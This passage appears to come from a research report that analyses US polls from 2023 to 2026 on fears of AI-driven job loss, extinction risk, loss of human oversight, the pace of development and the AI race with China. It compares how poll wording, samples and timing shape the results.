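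The two increases in Gallup's series occurred among different groups of workers. Between 2021 and 2023, worry more than doubled among workers with college degrees and stayed a little above 20% among those without, according to The Star's *Fear of being made obsolete grips college-educated US workers* (2023). Gallup also found larger increases in that period among younger workers and people earning less than $100,000. The 2026 increase appeared among workers both with and without degrees, according to Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian report on the poll. ChatGPT seems to have frightened mainly people whose work was most like what it could do, whereas the increase after the summer of 2025 was spread across a wider group.

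More people worry about losing a job than think they probably will, and the change was also smaller when Gallup asked about likelihood in a separate survey of the workforce. Sanders (2026) reported more alarm about replacement in February 2026, when 18% of workers thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025 (LatestLY, 2026).

More people report worry when a poll asks about their household than when it asks only about their own job. In June 2026, 53% of Americans feared that AI could put them or someone they lived with out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI* (2026). Retired people can say yes to that question, and workers can say yes because they fear for a spouse's or adult child's job. The 53% is therefore compatible with about three in ten workers fearing for their own jobs. In *About one in four Americans worry AI could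 take their job* (2026), from the survey firm Verasight, 23% of adults were concerned about losing their job to AI during 2026, but 28% of the sample didn't work. Among those who did, the share was about 32%, which is also close to three in ten.

Makridis (2026), in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, analysed four waves of Gallup data from 2023 to early 2026. Workers who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their jobs within five years as those who used it a few times a month or year, except where managers followed well-structured practices. Heavy users expect less harm from AI overall, but many of them probably do the kind of office work that AI does best, and they can see how much of it the tools already handle.

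The pattern reverses when people are asked about the whole job market. In August 2026, SurveyMonkey (2026) found daily users almost evenly split, with 35% more optimistic because of AI and 33% more pessimistic. Among people who used AI once a month or less, 7% were more optimistic and 52% more pessimistic. Frequent users can apparently fear for their own position while thinking AI will be good for workers in general.

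### YouGov's contrary result in 2025

In August 2024, 48% of employed Americans told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. By the end of June 2025, only 31% did, although the share worried about losing their own job or hours hadn't changed. The 17-point fall is well outside the margin of error, which is about 8 points for the change between two polls of roughly 500 workers each. Over nearly the same period, the share of YouGov respondents who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose by 13 points.

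If fear for jobs had caused the rise in general concern in the first half of 2025, it should have grown in the same panel, and it didn't. This is the best evidence in the job polls that something else caused the rise. It doesn't show that the cause was fear of advanced AI, because YouGov's respondents were also more worried that June about deepfakes, dependence on technology and the loss of human creativity.

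The question about industries differs from the ones Pew, Quinnipiac and Gallup ask: a nurse can expect AI to eliminate jobs in call centres but none in hospitals. People may also have learnt more between 2024 and 2025 about what AI does in their own work, and found it less impressive than they had feared. But this explanation fits the frequent-user data poorly, because the people who know AI best at work are the most worried.

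The question's context may also have affected the answers. In YouGov's August 2024 survey, *AI and Jobs poll results*, which was about work, the question on industries came third. In the spring 2026 survey it came nineteenth, after a question about jobs across the United States. People who have just forecast losses for the whole country may be more likely to treat their own industry as an exception. The wording was almost identical in the two polls, so it doesn't explain the difference in answers.

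YouGov found that the share of respondents expecting fewer jobs in their industry was back up to 41% by spring 2026. That was 10 points higher than in June 2025, a larger difference than chance would explain, and 7 points lower than in August 2024, a difference that could be chance. The June figure therefore looks like a low point, and other polls show one at about the same time. Worry about one's own job was 3 points lower in Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll than in 2023, Gallup's figure was 2 points lower, and the share expecting fewer jobs nationally was 2 points lower in the Bentley survey. Each of these declines could be chance, but together they make it very unlikely that fear for jobs was growing in early 2025.

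YouGov's results differ from the other pollsters' mostly in the size of the dip. The sharper conflict is over people's worry about their own jobs, which rose by 9 points in Quinnipiac's polls between April 2025 and March 2026 but by only 1 point in YouGov's between June 2025 and spring 2026. YouGov's question covers cuts in hours and pay as well as dismissal, which may be why its figure started higher, but that doesn't explain why the figure has stayed flat for almost three years.

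### Employment, hiring and layoffs

The best-known evidence that AI has already reduced employment concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, which runs payroll for millions of Americans, and ranked occupations' exposure to AI by how many of their tasks language models could do or speed up. From late 2022 to July 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13% relative to workers of the same age in the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations was steady or grew.

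Interest rates rose sharply from 2022, and technology companies stopped expanding after a hiring boom during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tried to rule out such causes by comparing workers within the same company in the same month, so that a slump affecting all of a company's staff equally couldn't produce the result. A slump could still produce it if struggling companies stop hiring junior programmers first. The result held when they left out technology firms, which weakens the end of the hiring boom as an explanation but doesn't eliminate it.

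In another 2025 paper, Hosseini and Lichtinger followed workers at about 285,000 American firms using CVs and job postings. At firms that had begun recruiting people to integrate generative AI, junior employment fell relative to other firms from early 2023, mostly because those firms hired fewer juniors. People who never got a first job don't appear in surveys of workers' fears for their own jobs, but they can still answer a question about jobs in the country, and young adults' answers to that question have changed the most.

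In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale, working with the Brookings Institution, found no discernible disruption of the labour market as a whole in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had in the early years of office computers and the internet, and part of the shift had begun before ChatGPT.

Both findings can be right. If young people in highly exposed occupations make up 2% of all workers, a 13% fall in their employment removes about 0.26% of all jobs. That fall is serious for a new computer science graduate, but it would be too small to notice in the national figures.

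Counts of layoffs also suggest a small direct effect, at least through 2025. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed to AI about 55,000 of the roughly 1.2 million job cuts that American employers announced that year. Employers in the country lay off about 55,000 people on an average day. The count relies on the reasons companies give, so it may include cuts that a company would have made anyway but prefers to credit to AI. It also misses any company that leaves vacancies unfilled without announcing it. Technology firms' cuts picked up in 2026, with 38,242 announced in May, the most since August 2024, according to Challenger figures reported by the Daily Caller News Foundation (2026), though that total covers cuts for every reason.

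Few Americans say they have lost a job to AI. In spring 2026, 2% of adults told YouGov that they had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI, and about 13% said this had happened to them or someone they knew. In another YouGov survey, reported in Fortune (2026), about 3% of workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6% said they had got a job that didn't exist before AI and 9% a promotion related to AI. That survey included only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost one and was still looking. Workers also can't always tell why an employer dismissed them.

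AI is taking over tasks much more often than whole jobs. In a July 2026 poll by the research group Epoch AI and Ipsos, one worker in five said AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor (Epoch AI, 2026). The most common such task was analysing data, at 7.1%. Epoch AI cautions that this doesn't necessarily mean full displacement, but many people have seen AI replace somebody's labour, even if nobody in their office lost a job.

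In the latest national figures, employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and revisions took another 78,000 from the previous two months, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The two measures can move in different directions because the job count comes from employers and the unemployment rate from households, and the rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. The slowdown came after every poll discussed here, so it can't have caused the rise in worry.

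### Executives' warnings

The best-known forecast of mass job losses came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. On 28 May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. In June Andy Jassy, head of Amazon, told staff that AI would probably shrink the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. Soon afterwards Jim Farley, head of Ford, predicted that AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly disagreed with Amodei, and economists were also divided.

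Political scientists call such statements elite cues, meaning signals from politicians, executives and experts that shape public opinion. These cues were unusual because they came from people who stood to profit. An executive who sells AI has reason to describe it as powerful, and one who is about to cut staff has reason to present the cuts as progress. Many Americans seem to believe what companies say about replacing workers. In the May 2026 CBS News poll, 78% thought AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI to replace human workers, and 68% thought they were trying to make people's tasks easier.

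Pollsters detected no immediate effect from the warnings. A month after Amodei's, YouGov found that workers were no more worried about their own jobs than the year before, and that fewer expected job losses in their industries. In Gallup's annual August survey of workers, the 2025 figure was still slightly below that of 2023. If the forecasts affected how secure people felt in their jobs, they did so slowly, perhaps through months of repetition and a series of layoffs that seemed to confirm them.

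The dates fit better for opinion about jobs in the country. Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll came six weeks before Amodei's warning, and YouGov's figure had reached its 2026 level by September. But there is no YouGov reading from that spring to show whether opinion in its panel changed over the summer or was already at that level.

### Losses, forecasts and the market for graduates

Measured job losses are the weakest of the three explanations. The relative decline in young workers' employment began in late 2022 or early 2023, but workers became no more worried about their own jobs over the next two years. When worry rose, it rose among people with and without degrees and among workers in their fifties, not just in the group where researchers had found an effect. A rise in general unemployment may have contributed, since the rate climbed from 4.2% in April 2025 to about 4.5% that November. But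 it has since fallen back, and Gallup's figure reached its high in August 2026.

The weak job market for graduates explains more of the anxiety among young people. In early 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put unemployment among recent graduates at 5.8%, the highest since 2021, and found that about 41% of those working had jobs that don't usually require a degree. SurveyMonkey has since found that 31% of students had changed the industry they were aiming for because of AI, or had considered doing so, compared with 23% of all workers.

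The poor graduate market can't easily explain young adults' fears about AI, because it was already poor when they were still fairly hopeful. In Gallup's 2025 survey, they were much less likely than people aged 45 to 59 to expect AI to reduce jobs. Their expectations of job losses rose sharply only in 2026, and were still below the older group's. Young people may have blamed the economy at first and AI later, after executives and the press had offered them that explanation. If so, forecasts and the graduate market would have acted together. This would also fit the rise in general concern about AI among adults under 30, which continued through 2025 and 2026. Among Americans aged 50 to 64, general concern fell between 2024 and 2026 while expectations of job losses edged up, so Pew's broader question must measure more than fear for jobs.

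Forecasts of job loss, together with announced layoffs, fit the timing best overall. The evidence is circumstantial because none of these polls recorded whether people had heard the warnings, so those who had can't be compared with those who hadn't. Direct experience is a serious alternative explanation, since many workers have seen AI take over a colleague's task and frequent users fear for their jobs much more than other people do.

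Under both explanations, jumps in AI's capabilities may still have contributed to the anxiety. A forecast that AI will do half of all entry-level office work is a claim about what AI will soon be able to do, and people may believe it because they have seen the tools improve. But the public's view of AI's abilities has changed only gradually. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people at giving financial advice fell by 6 points between 2023 and 2026, and that the share who thought AI was better than people hardly changed for most tasks.

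## Polls on speed, loss of control and human extinction

Pollsters have asked Americans about human extinction from AI in several ways, and the shares who seem worried range from 16% to 73%. Most of these questions are too new, or too rarely repeated, to show a trend. The main exception is from YouGov, which has asked members of its opt-in panel since April 2023 how concerned they are, if at all, about the possibility of AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth".

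### YouGov's series on extinction

| Dates | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

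The November 2023 figure comes from YouGov (2023), and MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, reported the one from late 2024.

Concern in YouGov's polls fell by 10 points between April 2023 and December 2024, then returned almost to its 2023 level. The 6-point rise from March to June 2025 is borderline statistically significant by itself. But the average of the two later readings is 7.5 points higher than the average of the two low ones, with a margin of error of about 4, so concern almost certainly rose. The share who were "very concerned" was 19% in early April 2023, 16% in June 2025 and 18% in spring 2026. Gallup's figures on whether AI does more harm than good also fell and then recovered, although they were still low in 2025.

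The question's wording has stayed the same, except that some surveys spell out "artificial intelligence (AI)". Some surveys sampled all adults and others only citizens, but that difference can't explain the dip. Two polls in April 2023, one of adults and one of citizens, got the same result. Non-citizens are also fewer than a tenth of adults, so the share who are worried would have to be more than 70 points higher among non-citizens than among citizens to move the total by 7 points.

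The effect of earlier questions in the survey is harder to rule out. In spring 2026, the extinction question was the last of 30 that YouGov published, straight after one about whether people trusted military leaders or AI more with decisions about deadly force. A run of questions like that might make people more worried. However, YouGov's March 2025 survey, in which concern about extinction was 8 points lower, opened with the same question as the 2026 one, which suggests that the two questionnaires were similar. That opening question asked people to tick words that described their feelings about advances in AI. The share ticking "concerned" was 47% both times, even though concern about extinction rose.

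Worry about extinction also grew only slightly faster than worry about more ordinary harms. Between March and June 2025, YouGov found 5-point rises in the shares who were very concerned about deepfakes (58% to 63%), dependence on technology (45% to 50%), loss of human creativity and drive (44% to 49%) and less face-to-face contact (41% to 46%). By spring 2026 none of the four had moved by more than another point, and concern about extinction had risen by only 2 more. The comparison is rough because the extinction figures include people who were only somewhat concerned. But if people had been reacting to more powerful AI, worry about extinction should have risen much more than worry about less face-to-face contact. From March 2025 to spring 2026, the two rose by 8 and 6 points respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. These figures fit a broad souring on AI better, although a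 jump in capabilities could have started it if people who become alarmed about one harm then rate all the others as more serious too.

Worry about extinction and general concern about AI have sometimes been highest in different age groups. In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. When Pew asked about concern and excitement over AI that summer, older adults were much more concerned than younger ones. Many young adults already worried about extinction in 2023, so discovering the idea is unlikely to explain the later rise in their general concern. The size of the age gap in YouGov's poll is uncertain because opt-in panels are unreliable for young adults.

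Frequent users were also more worried. In the same poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so frequent users weren't just more likely to agree with alarming statements. MarketingProfs reported that in late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. In January 2023, Monmouth had found no such difference between people who followed AI news and people who didn't. YouGov's results are consistent with people becoming frightened as they learn what AI can do, but age may explain much of the gap, since young adults use AI more.

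### Liberals and conservatives

The largest change measured by repeating the same question is among liberals. The share who worried that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly moved (45%, then 44%), according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If each poll included about 300 liberals, the margin of error on the change would be 8 to 10 points, about half of the 19-point rise.

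If liberals are about 30% of adults and moderates didn't change their minds, the rise among liberals would add 5 to 6 points to the national figure. But that figure was no higher in spring 2026 than in 2023. Either much of the rise among liberals came after that spring, or moderates had become less worried and offset it. The first seems more likely, given how much attention AI's dangers received that summer and autumn.

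Other polls also suggest a political gap has opened. In an August 2023 YouGov poll of registered voters, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to *Poll* (2023), a report by the radio station WIOD. In a September 2026 Politico poll, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 70% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's.

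Cues from political leaders explain this pattern better than a jump in capabilities does, because conservatives could see the same advances as liberals. Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and presents AI as an economic priority, so some of his supporters may have discounted warnings they would otherwise have believed, while some of his opponents may have found them more convincing. The two explanations are compatible, since new capabilities could have prompted the warnings and party loyalty may have determined who took them seriously.

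### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI's dangers in September 2026, soon after prominent warnings about AI agents acting outside their makers' control. The most widely quoted figure came from a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, in which 73% of adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

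For Politico's poll, the London firm Public First interviewed 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. The majority in the headline is therefore 63%, but it falls to 37% without the people who chose "moderate". About half of respondents thought AI leaders who warned that the technology could kill humanity believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

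The other September polls used broader questions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Someone could have this fear about capabilities without expecting extinction, since the harm could be an AI agent emptying bank accounts. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September. Respondents could have had any risk in mind, including unemployment.

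Reuters and Ipsos found that 73% of adults were worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). Quinnipiac's figure is the same, but it measures something different. The Reuters question combines worry about harm with a judgement about AI companies, which most Americans already distrusted. Someone who has never thought about extinction could agree because of deepfakes or what chatbots tell children.

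None of these results alone shows that fear had grown. Quinnipiac repeated one question from March, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers hardly changed. People may have become more afraid of future AI without expecting more trouble from the AI they use, but showing that would require earlier answers to the survival question.

### Why the estimates range so widely

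The figures vary widely, mainly because pollsters sometimes ask whether people are concerned about a possibility and sometimes whether they think it will happen. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument*, conducted from 29 May to 3 June, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, though few of them ranked AI among their top issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three causes most likely to lead to human extinction. Only 16% chose robots or AI, while 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 22% an asteroid.

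| Poll | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2025 | Picked AI or robots as one of the three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | Risk of AI destroying humanity is significant or almost certain | 37% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | AI is at least somewhat likely to end humanity | 44% |
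| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Concerned about the possibility of AI ending the human race | 45% |
| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | Risk of AI destroying humanity is at least moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

When a poll asks about human extinction, "How concerned are you about the possibility?" has two reasonable meanings. Some people will take it to mean "how much does this worry you, given how likely you think it is?" Others will take it to mean "how bad would it be?" and say they are very concerned because extinction would be very bad, however unlikely they think it is.

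Asking about likelihood instead of concern doesn't always lower the number much. In the April 2023 poll that asked about both, 46% were concerned about AI ending humanity and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. But 25% also thought an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. YouGov also found that 51% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years, but only 18% within ten. When a question has no deadline, people can agree because almost anything could happen eventually. Limiting people to three causes removes many of these casual answers. When they were limited this way in August 2025, only 2% picked aliens.

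When a poll limits the number of choices, people who worry about many things have to leave some out. In August 2025, 12% of Democrats picked AI, compared with 18% of Republicans, but 56% of Democrats used one of their picks on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. The question therefore measures how AI ranks among possible catastrophes, and it could miss a rise in fear of AI if other fears rose too. About 17% picked AI in an earlier round of the same question, from 2023 or before, so there is no sign of a rise by August 2025.

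People also report more concern about extinction when a poll names a cause. Early in the April 2023 poll, 43% were concerned about the human race ending for any reason. When YouGov then asked about nuclear weapons ending it, 66% were concerned, even though anyone worried about extinction by nuclear war should also be worried about extinction in general. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Something similar may have happened in 2026, when YouGov found 41% concerned about "a technology" ending the human race in February and 45% concerned about AI doing so in March. AI is a technology, so the second figure should have been no higher, although the 4-point difference could also be chance.

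Earlier questions can also affect the answers, and critics raised this about YouGov's first poll in April 2023. Its extinction question followed one that mentioned tech leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". In the second poll, YouGov put that question after the extinction one and first gave people the option of saying that extinction by AI was impossible (10% did). It still found 46% concerned. This is some evidence that the earlier question wasn't the main cause of the concern, but the second poll also began by asking whether humanity would end within ten, a hundred, a thousand or a million years. That may have raised concern by as much as moving the other question lowered it.

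Part of the gap between YouGov's 45% in spring 2026 and Quinnipiac's 73% in September is due to unsure respondents. In YouGov's survey, 18% said they weren't sure, while only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Leaving out the unsure raises YouGov's figure to 54%, which accounts for 9 of the 28 points. Much of the rest probably comes from wording. Quinnipiac asked about future systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, which is a much lower bar for concern than YouGov's AI that "will cause" the end of the human race. In August 2023, about three-quarters of voters in both parties already said AI could someday threaten humanity's existence, so a figure as high as Quinnipiac's would not have been surprising then. Some of the gap may also be a real rise in concern over the summer, as the figures for liberals suggest.

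Comparing only polls with the same wording, little of the apparent rise remains by spring 2026. Fear of extinction rose 7 to 9 points from its low in late 2024, but this only reversed an earlier fall. The evidence for a new high comes from after that spring and is mostly about liberals. A rise of 5 or 6 points since 2023 would be important, but it is far smaller than the difference between 45% and 73%, which someone reading the headlines in order might mistake for a change in opinion.

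### Loss of control

Far more people worry that AI will weaken human oversight than that it will cause extinction. In spring 2026, 57% of adult citizens told YouGov that they were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, and another 23% were somewhat concerned. Only 18% were very concerned about AI ending the human race. A decline of oversight could mean that operators lose control of an AI system, but it could also mean that an insurer lets software reject claims. When YouGov asked whom people trusted more to decide on the use of deadly force, 53% chose military leaders, 3% chose the military's AI systems and 16% trusted both equally. People can want a human to make such decisions without thinking that AI would ever escape human control.

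The same ambiguity affects the September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, in which about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Some respondents surely had runaway AI in mind, but others may have been thinking of self-driving trucks. Few people seem likely to say that human control is unimportant, whichever they have in mind.

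Quinnipiac separated two of these meanings in its September poll by asking whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Of those polled, 52% chose humans, 33% chose AI agents, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen. Even soon after the warnings about rogue agents, more people were chiefly concerned about human misuse. Both answers can reflect fear of AI's capabilities, since a terrorist who uses AI to design a weapon depends on what the AI can do. But people who fear misuse may be reacting to politics, crime or distrust of powerful companies as much as to any advance in AI. Because people had to choose between the two, the share who were worried about autonomous agents could be much higher than 33%.

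### The speed of development

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from a probability panel, conducted on 24–28 September 2026, 64% said so. Another 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said it was "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% said AI was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a Fox News poll in January 2026, 59% said AI was moving too quickly, 33% said it was moving at the right pace and 6% said it was moving too slowly (Draeger 2026, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*).

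The difference between 59% and 64% does not establish a rise over eight months, because two organisations asked in different words, and wording and sampling often produce 5-point differences. Fox did repeat a related question, and the share confident that the federal government could properly regulate AI was 39% in 2023 and 36% in 2026. Draeger describes this as growing doubt, but if each poll had a margin of error of about 3 points, the change could easily be chance.

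People can also have many reasons for thinking that AI is moving too fast, such as wanting schools to have time to adapt or workers to have time to retrain. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, a slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. That question comes closest to measuring whether people have noticed a jump in capabilities, but people can be surprised by progress without fearing it, and they may have been surprised as early as 2023.

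In polls, more people want to slow AI down than to stop it. Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 47% wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the Reuters poll, 55% said slowing development would be good and 13% said bad. In Politico's poll, which offered a starker choice, 48% agreed that AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue.

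Most Americans already supported a pause in 2023. In early April that year, shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for one, 69% of adults told YouGov that they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In a second poll that month, YouGov randomly gave each person one of three versions of the question. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it mentioned the letter's warnings and 60% when it added the critics' reply. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but only about 330 people saw each version, so the poll could have missed a real difference of several points. All three results are higher than the 48% who chose a pause in Politico's 2026 poll, but that option meant halting development because AI is already good enough, which is a much bigger step than pausing some kinds of AI for six months.

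## How people rank AI risks, competition with China and other issues

People can easily call every risk that a pollster mentions serious. Questions that make them choose between goals, rank problems or answer in their own words are a better test of whether their worries changed. We should first check whether many Americans ever worried about China.

### Views of China's lead

In June 2026, 36% of Americans said that China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI, 12% said that the United States was ahead, 18% called the two equal and 33% weren't sure, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). A year earlier, a Gallup survey found that only 15% were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025).

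Most Americans don't seem alarmed about being behind in AI. In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, but only about half of them chose "extremely". Another 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important.

AP-NORC got a similar result in September 2026 when it asked what the government's priorities for AI should be. People could rate every goal highly, but just under half of adults did so for competing with China, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control and for protecting workers. Most also gave high ratings to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, and about half did so for innovation, so competing with China came last of the six goals that Fortune lists.

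Republicans care more than Democrats about competing with other countries on AI. Labow reports that the two groups differed over this competition but gave similar ratings to human control, workers and innovation. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered American leadership in AI highly important.

The gap between age groups is even larger, at 26% of adults under 30 and 56% of those aged 65 and over. This doesn't fit the common account well, because adults under 30 are the group whose general concern most clearly rose from 2025 on. They don't seem to have worried much about China before then either, so they can hardly have turned away from that worry. In a poll from between late 2022 and mid-2024 by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, 43% of Americans agreed that the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk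 to American safety than rapid AI development at home, but only 23% of Generation Z agreed.

One result from 2026 seems to show more worry about China. Between February and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. Its summary reports that 43% expected a negative effect on "U.S. competition with China", which ranked eighth, far behind privacy (69%), children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). But 30% weren't sure about the effect on competition with China, the highest share for any area. Among people with an opinion, about 61% expected a negative effect on that competition and 62% expected one on jobs.

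However, in an earlier release of the results, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) worded the item as "Relations between the United States and China". Someone who expects AI to make the two governments more hostile would answer "negative" even if they thought America was winning. The center also warns against reading the list as a single ranking, since it asked about some areas in winter and others in summer.

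### Polls on China before and after DeepSeek

January 2025 was a likely time for China to become a leading public worry. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that had reportedly overtaken its rivals and cost only $6 million to develop. Share prices fell around the world, and commentators compared the news to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. Issues & Insights (2025), an opinion site, polled 1,478 adults on 29–31 January and concluded that the news bothered them "quite a bit".

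Two weeks later, however, most voters hadn't heard of DeepSeek. Morning Consult surveyed 2,076 registered voters on 13–15 February for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Of those voters, 57% had never heard of the company and another 26% had heard of it but didn't know much about it, while 19% had never heard of ChatGPT.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) also asked about China's progress in general. 47% said that China's advances threatened national security, 30% that China could overtake the American economy and eliminate American jobs, and 23% that they weren't concerned. The question began with the statement that China's latest models were now on a par with American ones, and it offered no answer for people who were only slightly worried. So the 77% who chose an alarming answer probably overstates how many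 people were worried about China before the pollster raised it. The economic answer also mixes fear of China with fear for jobs, which the common account treats as separate.

Another question in that poll provides the best evidence that something like China was once a leading worry. When voters picked the AI issues they wanted the administration to address, national security came top, and 76% thought it likely that foreign actors would use AI to harm the United States, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. But fear of an attack is different from fear of losing a race, since a country can have the best AI in the world and still suffer a cyberattack. Someone who fears that a foreign government will use AI to cause mass harm is worried about AI's capabilities, even if they have China in mind. Some of the apparent shift from worry about China to worry about AI's capabilities may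 therefore be a change in how people describe the same fear.

Later polls in 2025 found that most Americans wanted the United States to lead in AI, including the survey described in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) found in November that 69% of voters said they would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning the AI race. TechNet is a lobby group for technology companies, and its question was hypothetical. The answers may partly reflect a general concern about adversaries winning, whatever the competition.

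People can want the United States to lead in AI without being anxious. In a December 2024 poll that TechNet also sponsored, three in five adults said AI would improve the country's ability to compete (Axios, 2024). So a month before DeepSeek became famous, most people apparently saw AI as an advantage in international competition.

None of these questions was repeated over time, so the polls can't show whether worry about China fell after 2025. Pew's 43% in 2026 is lower than the majority RAND describes, but it rises to 77% if people who answered "somewhat important" are included. The polls do suggest that many people express concern about China when a pollster raises it, but few raise it themselves. In June 2025, five months after DeepSeek's release, Pew asked people why they rated AI's risks as high, and China wasn't among the three most common reasons. Officials and executives had been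 arguing about the race for years by then, but it is hard to find a time when it was the public's main worry about AI.

### Choosing between safety and the lead over China

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter rules for AI even if that meant potentially giving up the lead to China. A majority did, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, but by a smaller margin than other voters.

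Some people who chose regulation may not have seen a trade-off. If losing the lead is only a possibility, they may doubt that rules would cause it. They may also think there is no lead to lose, as Pew found that only 12% of adults thought the United States was ahead of China. Others don't mind who leads. Some of the majority surely did put safety first, but their answers to this question can't be distinguished from those of people who saw no conflict.

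A Quinnipiac University Poll question from September 2026 has a similar problem. 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. But 77% in the same poll wanted companies to slow down or pause anyway, so most respondents wouldn't have seen slower development as a drawback. The question also asked about one attractive proposal, which usually gets more support than it would as one of two options, and it didn't mention China.

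Other pollsters have worded the choice in ways that favour caution even more. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, asked voters to choose between "a careful controlled approach" that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. According to TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach. But because that approach included protection from adversaries, even voters who mainly feared China had a good reason to choose it. In a second question, 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, and 23% wanted it to race ahead of China.

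In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), mandatory standards beat every alternative offered. This makes it less likely that one badly chosen alternative explains the result, but the institute wrote all the alternatives.

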